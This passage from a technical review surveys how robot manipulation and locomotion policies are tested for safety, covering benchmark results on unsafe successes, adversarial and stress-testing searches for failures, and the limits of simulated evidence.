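Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365. Three policies ran on both, so there are 24 distinct policies and 27 policy-benchmark entries. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and each policy attempted every task 20 times, or 200 runs per suite. On RoboCasa-365, each policy attempted each of 18 types of kitchen task 50 times. The total is 22,500 runs.

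Fifteen LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs, and 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs violated a limit. The table shows three policies from each benchmark.

| Policy | Benchmark | Successful runs | Safe runs | Successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.4% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25.5% |
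| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 15.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 55.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38.0% |

GR00T-N1.7 succeeds far more often than OpenVLA-7B, but fewer of its runs are safe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest success rate in the kitchen but ranks sixth of nine for safety. Within a suite, the success and safety rankings agree only weakly, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.34 (1 means identical rankings, and about 0 means unrelated ones). The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five suites.

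Success and safety are still related. In the runs Fan and colleagues compared, 58% of failures contained a violation, compared with 22% of successes, so a policy that fails less often may also cause less damage. They also checked whether some policies looked safe because they did nothing. In 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and suite, the robot touched something in every run, and leaving out the runs without contact changed each safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points.

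Averages over a suite can hide which tasks the violations occur in. When OpenVLA-7B had to pick up a bowl next to a cookie box, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, but only 7 of the 20 were safe. When the bowl was on the stove, all 20 runs were successful and safe. In 15 of 58 tasks, at least a fifth of every policy's successes were unsafe. A developer who sees only the suite average can't tell whether to retrain the policy or rearrange the objects around the robot.

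### How far the results depend on the limits

Fan and colleagues rescored the same runs with different limits. The table shows the share of successful runs that were unsafe, averaged over policies.

| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard limits | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Contact force 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Contact force 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Displacement 10 mm | 17.4% | 45.8% |
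| Displacement 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| 500 N, 50 mm, 30° and 176 N·m together | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The force limit matters most. The displacement limit has almost no effect in the kitchen, where it applies to only a third of the runs and few of those break it. With all the limits relaxed, nearly a fifth of the kitchen successes are still unsafe, so the gap between success and safety there doesn't depend on strict limits. On LIBERO, relaxing the limits cuts the unsafe share of successes from 19.6% to 2.4%, so the gap there is mostly due to strict limits.

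The relaxed limits are very lenient, since a 50 mm push could knock a glass off a shelf. But the standard limits may be too strict for some contacts. Pressing on a solid worktop with 201 N exceeds a limit meant for contact with people, but it may do no harm. The percentages therefore measure how often policies exceed these limits, and the share of violations that would cause damage is unknown.

The simulator also affects the measured forces. Both benchmarks use MuJoCo, which calculates contact once per time step and so smooths out short, hard impacts. A real collision could have a higher peak force than the one logged.

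Changing the limits also changes the rankings. Under six moderate changes, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, but this figure includes many cases in which no score changed. Without those cases, the correlation was 0.75, and the top policy stayed the same in 39 of 57 comparisons. When the force limit rose to 500 N, all five suites had either a different safest policy or a new tie for first place. The benchmark can separate good policies from poor ones, but it can't reliably identify the safest policy.

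### Training on the safety labels

The scores can also serve as training data. Fan and colleagues ran one policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, 1,600 times on the tasks of one LIBERO suite. It succeeded 1,577 times, and 202 of those successes were unsafe. They then formed 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting state. They used direct preference optimization to train the policy to favour the safe run in each pair.

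The safety rate on 200 new starting states rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The gain varied considerably across the runs, with safety rates of 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. Training the policy just to imitate its own safe successes raised the rate to only 86.0%, so the comparison with unsafe runs seems to matter.

The higher safety rate reflects a narrow improvement. In almost all the unsafe successes in the training data, the robot moved a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm, so the policy mainly learned to leave neighbouring objects alone and had little chance to learn to press more gently. The same scoring program also produced both the training labels and the final scores, so neither covered hazards that the program misses. A developer who trains on a benchmark's labels needs a different test to show that the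 policy has become safer in general.

### Hazards before, during and after the task

LIBERO consists of ordinary tasks, few of which have a shortcut that could cause an accident. *SafeStage* uses 97 simulated tasks, each with at least one safe solution and a more direct one that is unsafe. The benchmark groups the tasks by the moment when safety should first change what the robot does.

In 27 tasks, the hazard exists before the robot moves the target. For example, the robot must put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. Moving the can before the bottle is a violation. In 40 tasks, the hazard arises during the movement, as when the arm carries a dumbbell past a fragile pair of glasses. In the other 30, the hazard remains after the task. An orange may touch the plate, which counts as a success, and then roll off. The simulation therefore continues for five seconds after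 the robot reaches its goal.

Four policies attempted each task 30 times with an ordinary instruction.

| Hazard | Successful runs | Safe and successful runs | Successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target moves | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After the task | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

The 71% shows that these policies rarely detect the trap built into every task. Because every task has a trap, the figure doesn't estimate how often a robot would cause trouble in a typical kitchen. The automatic scores are fairly trustworthy for visible events. People who watched videos of 240 runs without seeing the scores agreed with 95.8% of the violations the program had flagged, and the program had flagged 98.8% of the violations they identified. But viewers can easily miss a brief contact, so their labels don't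 verify the smallest violations.

In the same test, a general request to work safely raised the share of safe successes only from 9.8% to 10.1%. A precise warning, such as an instruction not to move the can until the bottle is safe, lowered it to 5.9%. The precise warning made violations after the task less common, but violations during the movement rose from 67.9% to 77.9% of runs. This may be because the longer instructions differed from those in the policies' training, although *SafeStage* doesn't test this explanation. Operators can't assume that such a policy will follow a safety rule added to its instruction.

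### Rules about order, and damage that adds up

Some rules concern the order of events. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, check whether a robot touches a clean bowl after raw food without sanitising first, or lets go of an object before it is fully inside a cabinet. They write such rules in a temporal logic that gives yes-or-no answers. The rule for a stable grasp is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released})\big)$$

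where $\mathbf{G}$ again means "always" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Once the robot grasps an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. An ordinary monitor for this rule can detect only one violation per run, because the rule then stays broken. Huang and colleagues reset the monitor when the robot recovers, so they can count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

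They also divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. Suppose one policy grasps ten objects and loses two, while another grasps one object and loses it. The second policy has fewer violations, but its rate is 1 per grasp, compared with 0.2 for the first. Counting violations per run would favour a policy that hardly attempts the task.

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 RoboCasa tasks, though not every policy on both. On LIBERO, the more successful policies had lower violation rates, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa, the correlation was +0.66, which fits the paper's claim that the most capable policies are often the least safe. But this is weak support, because the correlation comes from only five policies and is not statistically significant. Task length had a clearer effect, with the violation rate rising from about 0.03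 per opportunity in the shortest kitchen tasks to about 0.075 in the longest.

In plating and serving tasks, successful runs had a higher rate (about 0.10) than all runs together (about 0.06). The robots apparently reached the goal through unsafe contact, so choosing successful runs as training examples would have favored the rougher ones.

A yes-or-no rule treats a contact of 201 N and one of 500 N alike, and *MANIGUARD* (2026) uses rules of the same kind. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure accumulated damage instead. Every object and the robot start with 100 health points and lose some at each time step in which the load on them is too high:

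$$d = \Lambda \max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0\big)$$

$F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, which is large in an impact. $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, which is large when something squeezes the object. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each force, $E$ is the load it can bear without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up above that load. A paper cup would have a high $\beta$, because squeezing deforms it more easily than dropping it does.

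In an invented example, $E$ is 200 N, both weights are 1 and $\Lambda$ is 0.02. A single step with an impact of 500 N deducts 6 points, as do three steps with impacts of 300 N each. Either run leaves the object with 94 points, below the 95 that the benchmark requires for a safe completion. The severity score of Fan and colleagues would rate the first run 1 and the second 0.5, because it uses only the peak impact. The peak is more informative for an object that breaks at once, such as an egg, while the sum is more informative for one that wears out gradually.

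Because the simulator subtracts damage at every step, $\Lambda$ has to change when the time step does. Developers also set the damage parameters for each object by hand. Balaji and colleagues aim for qualitatively realistic damage, so a health score of 94 doesn't predict whether a particular glass would crack. The benchmark's main advantage is that it covers more kinds of harm, including damage from heat, cold and liquids as well as mechanical damage. It models heat, cold and liquid damage only in the 17 of its 32 tasks that use OmniGibson, because RoboCasa, the simulator for the other 15, doesn't provide the necessary signals.

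Older benchmarks such as Safety Gym and GUARD helped standardise tests that measure safety costs separately from reward. They mostly used navigation and simple control problems, with costs for events such as collisions, and did not model physical damage. They remain useful for comparing learning algorithms, but a low cost on these benchmarks is little evidence that a robot will handle crockery safely.

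### Instructions that a robot should refuse

A robot can be dangerous without exceeding any physical limit. If it gently puts a sealed tin into a microwave and turns the microwave on, the forces, tilt and torques may all be acceptable. Detecting the hazard requires knowing what the objects are. Huang and colleagues therefore label 262 kinds of object and appliance with properties such as "fragile" or "microwavable". One rule against heating unsuitable items covers every combination of object and appliance with the relevant labels, but it won't detect the hazard if a label is missing.

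Some instructions are themselves unsafe, such as a request to pour bleach into soup. According to *SafeStage*, LIBERO-Safety (Cui et al., 2026) includes unsafe instructions that a robot should refuse. LIBERO-Safety also counts safety as part of success, so its success rates are not comparable with those from ordinary LIBERO tasks.

Refusal is hard to score when a policy outputs only movements, because the tester can observe only that it didn't carry out the instruction. A policy that misinterpreted the instruction or never moved would also pass. Testers can address this by pairing each dangerous instruction with a harmless one in the same scene. If a policy leaves 90 of 100 dangerous instructions undone but completes only 12 of 100 harmless ones, the undone instructions are probably due to inability rather than refusal.

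Other tests examine written plans. IS-Bench, for example, checks whether an AI agent recognises household risks and adds precautions to its plan. But a robot with a sensible plan can still move unsafely. In *SafeStage*, policies that received an explicit warning about a hazard in the starting scene violated the safety condition in 90.8% of runs. A robot that combines a planner with a separate movement policy therefore needs a test of the two together.

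### Scripted commands for walking robots

In AGILE, Zhao and colleagues test a simulated humanoid with a scripted sweep of forward speeds, sideways speeds, turning rates and body heights, which is the equivalent of a fixed scene for walking robots. A 50-second sweep gave an average forward-speed error of 0.070 m/s. Ten 50-second tests with random commands gave an average error of 0.142 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.019 that fell to 0.003 only when each test lasted 500 seconds. A scripted sweep can therefore reveal a small change between two versions of a policy in far less time.

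The sweep also makes the policy look better. The error is twice as large under random commands, probably because they change abruptly every two seconds. A robot that follows a gentle sweep well might still stumble when an operator suddenly reverses the joystick, so testers need both kinds of test, which AGILE includes.

Besides counting joint-limit violations, the software measures the joints' acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a humanoid to dance with and without a method that smooths its movements. Both versions completed the dance on the physical robot, but without the smoothing, the motors audibly oscillated at high frequency. That version also had higher acceleration and jerk in simulation, more joint-limit violations and a larger share of its motion energy above 10 Hz. These measurements revealed a hardware problem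 that could not be seen from task success alone, but the evidence comes from one dance and doesn't show how much the oscillation would shorten the motors' life.

Zhao and colleagues repeat the scripted tests in a second simulator. They train the policy in Isaac Lab and export it with a file that specifies the joint order, action scaling and observation format. The test program uses this file to run the policy in MuJoCo with the same commands and measurements. A gait that exploits an error in one simulator's contact model may fail in the other. Testing in both simulators can still miss an error in the robot model they share, such as a wrong mass.

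The tests also show why the evaluation has to use the policy that will run on the robot. A "teacher" policy had exact information that a real robot lacks, and two "student" policies learned to imitate it from sensor data. In the same sweep, the students had forward-speed errors of 0.097 and 0.116 m/s, compared with the teacher's 0.070, so safety results for the teacher would not apply to either student.

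Zhao and colleagues had no motion-capture system for the hardware tests and judged the transfer from simulation by watching the robots. The robots completed their tasks without visible instability, but there are no hardware measurements to compare with the errors in simulation.

### Missing signals and missing scenes

A simulated test can detect only the hazards that its log can record. The scenes of Fan and colleagues contain no people, hot surfaces or liquids. Even if a simulation included every hazard, the scoring program would have information that a physical robot lacks, such as the exact position of every object. Fan and colleagues estimate that a standard robot arm can directly measure three of the nine signals that their limits depend on. Another five need calibrated sensors or models, and the ninth, which tracks neighbouring objects, requires external cameras or similar equipment.

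Their own hardware pilot had this problem. They used an SO-101, a cheap arm with five joints and a gripper, to put four kinds of packaged food into a box. The arm has no calibrated force sensing, so they scored only two of the eight constraint families, object slip and the movement of neighbouring objects. One of the researchers judged both from video. The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 runs, but in four of those successes the package slipped or fell too early and still landed in the box. The pilot confirms that unsafe successes happen on real robots, but it cannot validate the simulated contact forces, which account for most of the violations in the kitchen.

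The choice of scenes limits the evidence just as much. On LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed about 75% of its runs successfully and safely, while another version of the same model did so in 11% of its runs in *SafeStage*. The two versions had different training, and the tasks differ in difficulty, but the *SafeStage* tasks also contain hazards that an ordinary pick-and-place test may never present. More runs on LIBERO would make its score more precise, but they would not test the policy on hazards missing from its scenes, such as a bottle on top of a coffee can.

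## Searching a simulator for the conditions that make a policy fail

Fixed test scenes cover only the conditions their designers thought of, and random changes to those scenes rarely produce a failure that requires several things to go wrong in order. Failure search instead uses optimisation to repeatedly change the simulated conditions in ways that bring the policy closer to failing. It can topple a walking robot that survived every random push. However, some of the conditions it finds may never occur in reality, and it does not measure how often a failure would happen.

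### Why random pushes miss some falls

Suppose a robot falls only after one specific sequence of ten pushes, one per control step, each in one of four directions. A random sequence matches it about once in a million attempts ($4^{10}$ is 1,048,576), and in most other sequences the pushes partly cancel out. If a search program detects that the robot is leaning after the first three pushes, it can keep those three and vary the fourth.

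In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared four standard tests with a learned adversary on a simple controller for ANYmal, which they trained with the published code of Rudin and colleagues. They commanded the simulated robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The standard tests pushed its trunk with up to 100 N along each axis: a constant force, a random force that changed every two seconds, the maximum force in a new direction every two seconds, and an impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

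Unlike the standard tests, the adversary could also change the force at every control step. Shi and colleagues did not try random forces that changed as quickly, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of faster changes from that of well-chosen ones. Training with random forces of up to 100 N, changing five times a second, helped a controller withstand larger forces than one without that training, but a new adversary with the same limit could still make it fail.

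People also struggled to find the weakness. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simple controller in simulation, using joysticks to push the trunk and override the sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that could act only five times a second and had no joint readings needed 1.38 seconds. But the adversary had trained in simulation beforehand, so the result is only weak evidence of what an expert could find in a month.

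### The most likely route to a failure

Adaptive stress testing, an earlier form of failure search, comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The method looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It favors probable sequences because almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough, such as an oncoming car swerving across the road at the last moment.

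If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $p$ is the probability density of the disturbance, the search solves

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure by step } T$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose wind gusts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10 N. One gust of 40 N followed by three calm steps delivers the same total push as four gusts of 10 N, but the four small gusts are about 400 times as likely. If both sequences topple the robot, the search ranks the four small gusts higher.

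To find such sequences by reinforcement learning, engineers define a reward for the adversary. In the standard version, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that ends without a failure lowers the adversary's reward by the distance from failure. A near miss scores better than a wide one, so the adversary can improve before it has caused any failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box, so a tester can use the method without knowing how the policy works internally. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently.

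Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. A robot developer could use it after a software update to look for falls that the old policy would have avoided.

### Building an adversary for a walking robot

Shi and colleagues limited the size of each disturbance instead of modelling its probability. Their adversary is a second policy that receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a disturbance at every control step. Their harder target was a controller that had been used on the ANYmal robot in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments.

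| Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|
| Velocity commands | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | ±3° about each axis |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The 3° limit comes from measurements of the real robot walking on a flat indoor floor, where its orientation estimate differed from motion-capture data by almost 3° at the peaks. Shi and colleagues left out joint sensor errors, which are negligible on modern robots, and motor failures, which need separate tests.

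At each step, the adversary's reward is

$$r^{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_1 g_z + c_2(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\Big)$$

The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step on which the robot has not failed. The second uses $g_z$, which rises from −1 when the robot stands to 1 when it lies on its back. The third rewards rolling and pitching of the trunk, and the fourth rewards joint torques $\tau_j$ above their limits. These last three terms reward partial progress. Removing either the second and third terms or the fourth term increased training from 240 iterations to 650 or more. The adversary still caused falls in those cases, but it caused none when the first term was removed.

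An adversary that received the negative of the walking policy's own reward also failed to make the robot fall. It made the robot follow its commands badly and strain its motors. A fall ends the episode, which stops the penalties for bad walking. If bad walking earns the robot −0.1 per step, 500 steps bring its total to −50, while an early fall leaves the total near 0. In that case, the adversary earns more reward by keeping the robot upright.

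Adversaries also tend to flip between the largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors rarely do. To discourage this, Shi and colleagues subtract $\lambda \prod_i \lVert\theta^i\rVert_\infty$ from the adversary's training objective, where $\theta^i$ are the weights in layer $i$ of its neural network. The product bounds how much a small change in the network's input can change its output, so penalizing it makes the disturbances smoother.

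### A proven controller loses its balance

The adversary used only commands and orientation errors to destabilise the competition controller on flat ground, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The team stopped the hardware run just before the robot would have fallen, to avoid damage. When they scaled the orientation error down to at most 2°, the attack failed in both settings. The agreement between simulator and robot is good evidence that the weakness is real. But the 2° result applies to one attack, and a better adversary might succeed with a smaller error.

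In simulation, no single kind of disturbance within the limits made the robot fall under this controller, but every combination of two or three kinds did. The controller would therefore have passed a test programme that varied one factor at a time. On stairs, the adversary first turned the robot towards an edge and then tried to make it fall.

Each training run tends to settle on one strategy, so Shi and colleagues changed the reward weights to look for other failures. They found commands and sensor errors that made the robot's trunk hit its own leg, and others that pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. They also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 that ran a conventional controller, which plans its steps from the equations of motion, so such weaknesses are not limited to learned policies.

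*Keep on Going* (2025) applies the idea to humanoids and limits the number of steps on which the adversary may interfere. The limit makes the adversary learn which moments are critical, rather than waste much of its effort on moments when the robot is stable.

### Repair, then attack again

Developers can also use an adversary to improve the policy. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition controller with a 5% chance of meeting the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained controller, and it failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also stayed up against the new adversary while an operator pushed it by hand. Retraining had little effect on how well the robot followed commands, changing its average error by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain. A much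 larger share of adversarial practice could have made the robot too cautious.

The second attack has to come from a newly trained adversary, because the old one exploits only the weakness it already found. In another experiment, the team deliberately trained the simple controller without sideways pushes. The first adversary learned to push it over to the left. Further training fixed that, but a second adversary then pushed it over to the right. A tester who only replayed the first attack would have approved the controller after the first fix.

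### An archive of difficult terrain

A developer learns about only one weakness from a single worst case. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) describes a program that collects many kinds of failure at once. The program builds each terrain from eight bumps or hollows, and eight numbers set the position, width, steepness, rotation and height of each one. A simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, then tries to cross the terrain at 0.75 m/s.

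The program adds up five penalties, for turning errors, forward and sideways speed errors, hard foot contacts and stumbles. It sorts terrains by each penalty's share of the total and by whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground, and for each combination it keeps only the hardest terrain. A terrain that mainly causes stumbling therefore never displaces one that mainly causes turning errors. The robot attempts each terrain 20 times from slightly different starting states, and the score is

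$$f = \sum_j \text{mean}(P_j) - \sum_j \text{std}(P_j) - 2u$$

where $P_j$ is penalty $j$ and $u$ is the share of attempts without a pelvis collision. (The program sets $u$ to 0 for terrains that never cause one.) Subtracting the standard deviation favours terrains on which the robot fails in the same way each time, which makes the failure easier to study.

After about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards, the archive held 930 terrains, 598 of them with collisions. On one terrain, Cassie kept veering to the same side along a narrow platform. It did so only at a particular platform width, so a hand-built course might well have missed the problem.

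Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then further trained the Cassie controller and a similar one for ANYmal on three sets of terrain, and tested them on new terrain. The table shows the share of successful crossings.

| Extra training | Cassie, archive terrain | Cassie, hard random terrain | ANYmal, archive terrain | ANYmal, hard random terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built terrain only | 74.3% | 92.8% | 59.8% | 86.5% |
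| Half hand-built, half hard random | 87.6% | 98.2% | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Half hand-built, half archive | 95.7% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 97.6% |

Training on the archive helps most when the test terrain comes from the same archive, which may resemble the training terrain. On hard random terrain, its advantage over random training is only 0.8 points for Cassie and 2.2 for ANYmal. A robot counts as successful if its trunk or pelvis hits nothing, even if it gets stuck in front of an obstacle. All the experiments were simulated, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge that some of the terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross.

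### Correcting the simulator with a few real tests

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator's own errors, and the real robot may fail where the simulated one succeeds. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a small number of tests on the target system to decide which simulated failures to believe. They first run a few random tests on the target and fit a model that predicts how badly it will do in other scenarios. For each new candidate, they adjust the prediction using cheap simulations of similar scenarios:

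$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} + \beta\,(\bar{s}_{\text{extra}} - \bar{s}_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the model's average prediction for a sample of nearby scenarios, $\bar{s}_{\text{paired}}$ is the simulator's average for the same sample, and $\bar{s}_{\text{extra}}$ is its average for additional scenarios in the neighbourhood. The weight $\beta$ grows with the correlation between the simulator's results and the model's predictions. If the average predicted error is 0.6, the two simulator averages are 0.9 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.8. The method selects a batch of candidates that have high estimates and differ from the scenarios already tested, runs them on the target and refits the model.

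Each method had 30 tests on a Unitree Go2, 10 picked at random and 20 chosen by the method. A test counted as a failure if the average error in following velocity commands was more than 0.7. With the new method, 60% of tests were failures, compared with 50% for an existing search method. Errors of at least 1.0 occurred in 20% of the new method's tests and none of the existing method's. The difference between 60% and 50% could be chance, since there were only two repetitions and a spread of about 10 points. These failures are also poor tracking rather than safety violations, although a tester could measure contact force or peak torque instead.

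The benefit depends on how well the simulator matches the target. In a driving task where the correlation between the two was about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, the simulator added little. In an image-recognition task with a correlation of about 0.5, using the simulator raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%.

### Mapping the edge of failure and setting a gate

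*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps the region where failures begin. A simulated arm picks up an object and puts it down in runs that vary eight settings, including friction, mass, object size and the number of obstacles. The first stage spreads 10,000 runs with a Franka arm evenly over all the settings, and does the same with a UR5e arm and fewer settings. The program then divides the range of each continuous setting into ten bins and finds those where the Franka succeeded in 30–70% of runs. The second stage runs the Franka another 10,000 times in that region, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

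These runs all used a scripted controller, so the map does not describe a learned policy. From the Franka data, Kim derives the friction $\mu^{*}$ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^{*}(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

For a 0.1 kg object, this gives 0.43. For a 1 kg object it gives 0.82, but the paper's text lists 0.62, so a user should refit the boundary before relying on it. Kim also proposes a friction of 0.49 as an operating limit because success crosses 50% there on average. A robot working at that limit would fail about half the time, so a factory would need a much stricter limit.

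The last step is a gate, which a policy passes only if it meets five requirements together.

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per run | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate |

Separate requirements prevent a policy from using speed to make up for collisions. But any contact between the arm and an object other than the target, however light, counts as a collision, so the gate doesn't measure severity. ROBOGATE also calculates a weighted score out of 100, which allows such trade-offs. One policy scored 49 without picking up any objects, because it finished quickly and hit nothing.

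### Seven models at 0%

Kim tested seven VLA entries in 68 scenarios. Every entry failed all 68, while the scripted controller succeeded every time. The entries cover six models, since GR00T N1.6 was tested both before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version had completed 97.65% of its runs on a LIBERO suite in the MuJoCo simulator. Kim concludes that a high benchmark score does not predict whether a policy is ready for industrial work.

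A policy that depends on camera images can fail when the simulator changes. In the GS-Playground experiment, policies from three simulators never lifted the cube on a real arm. But a faulty connection between the VLA models and ROBOGATE's simulator would also produce a 0% success rate, and Kim has not ruled this out. The evidence against a faulty connection is the scripted controller's perfect score, but that controller doesn't need camera images or the software that converts a VLA model's outputs into joint targets, so it could succeed even if either were faulty.

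Several details make a fault plausible. The models failed even with standard objects in the centre of the table under normal light. The conversion software multiplies every model's position outputs by the same 0.02 m. SmolVLA collided in 66 of 68 runs, which Kim attributes to a probable mismatch in the scale of its actions. The paper also reports two collision counts for another model, Octo-Small (8 and 14). It states in one place that the camera and environment were the same in both simulators, and in another that the objects, tables and camera positions differed.

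Kim's company, AgentAI, offers ROBOGATE, so it benefits from a result that makes such a tool look necessary. The software is open source, so outsiders could check the result by replaying successful recorded movements through the same conversion software, or by fine-tuning one model on demonstrations from ROBOGATE's own scenes. If the fine-tuned model succeeded, the interface would be sound and the 0% would reflect unfamiliar scenes. Until someone does this, the scores are weak evidence about the models. Kim did not test the models on real robots, so the scores are not evidence of how they behave there.

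### Looking for hazards in generated video

Conventional simulators need a three-dimensional model of every object, which makes unusual hazards slow to build. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, replaced the physics engine with Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo. They fine-tuned Veo on robot recordings so that, given the robot's planned poses and an image of the scene, it generates the images the cameras would record next. The policy acts on those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

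An image editor adds an object or a person to a photograph of the workspace to create a hazard. A language model then keeps only scenarios that contain a hazard and an ambiguity that can be resolved safely only by using both the image and the instruction. The team left out instructions that are dangerous in themselves, because a separate filter could reject those without running the policy. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block beside it, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The team staged both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

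They do not report how many predicted hazards failed to reappear in reality, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. More than 1,600 real trials support using the simulator to rank policies by success, but they don't validate it for safety. The simulator also underestimates success rates, handles contact with small objects poorly and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. A video contains no force measurements, so it can show that the gripper touched a hand but not whether it pressed with 20 N or 200 N. The method is most useful for suggesting scenes to stage with props.

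### Whether the failures are realistic

Developers can object that an adversary causes failures by creating conditions that no real robot will meet. Limiting the size of each disturbance only partly addresses this objection. An orientation error of 3° is realistic, but the adversary introduces it at the worst moment, and real sensor errors are not timed to make the robot fail.

Real disturbances tend to arrive when the robot is already struggling to balance. Shi and colleagues note that orientation errors tend to grow on slippery ground and when something pushes the robot, which is also when balance is hardest to keep. An operator who sees the robot stumble may also give it a sudden new command. Adaptive stress testing more directly addresses the objection that the failures found may be too unlikely to matter, because it ranks them by probability, but it needs a sound model of the disturbances.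 The most convincing reply is to reproduce the failure on the real robot, as Shi and colleagues did.

A developer who finds a failure within measured limits should therefore fix it even if its probability is unknown, particularly when the fix reduces performance as little as it did on ANYmal. Impassable terrain or an object that appears from nowhere is a fault in the test, and training on it could make the policy worse.

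### Empty searches and missing frequencies

A search may find no failures because the policy is robust or because the search is weak. The competition controller looked safe against every adversary that could apply only one kind of disturbance, and an adversary with a badly chosen reward caused no falls. Lee and colleagues note that such methods generally cannot prove that no failures exist. Finding no failures is more informative if the tester states what the adversary could change, within what limits, and after how much training. The tester can also train a policy with a deliberate weakness, as Shi and colleagues did by leaving sideways pushes out of training, and check that the search finds that weakness.

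A successful search does not measure how often a policy would fail in use, because it selects difficult conditions. With the simple controller, ANYmal fell in none of the standard push trials but in all of the adversarial ones. In ROBOGATE, the scripted Franka controller's success rate rose from 33.3% in the first stage to 63.9% in the second only because the program sampled different conditions, so neither figure predicts how often the arm would succeed in a factory.

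The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If the most likely sequence of conditions that makes a robot fall has a probability of one in a billion, but a million equally likely variations also end in a fall, the total probability is about one in a thousand. Estimating that total requires a model of how often each condition occurs in use and enough trials to support the estimate.

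## Safety trials on the real robot

A simulator can accurately predict how often a policy completes its task but be badly wrong about how often the policy violates a limit, so testers also need to count violations on the physical robot. To reduce the risk of injuring someone or damaging the robot during these trials, testers start with the motors off and add motion, speed, load and contact in stages.

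### Five stages, from motors off to contact

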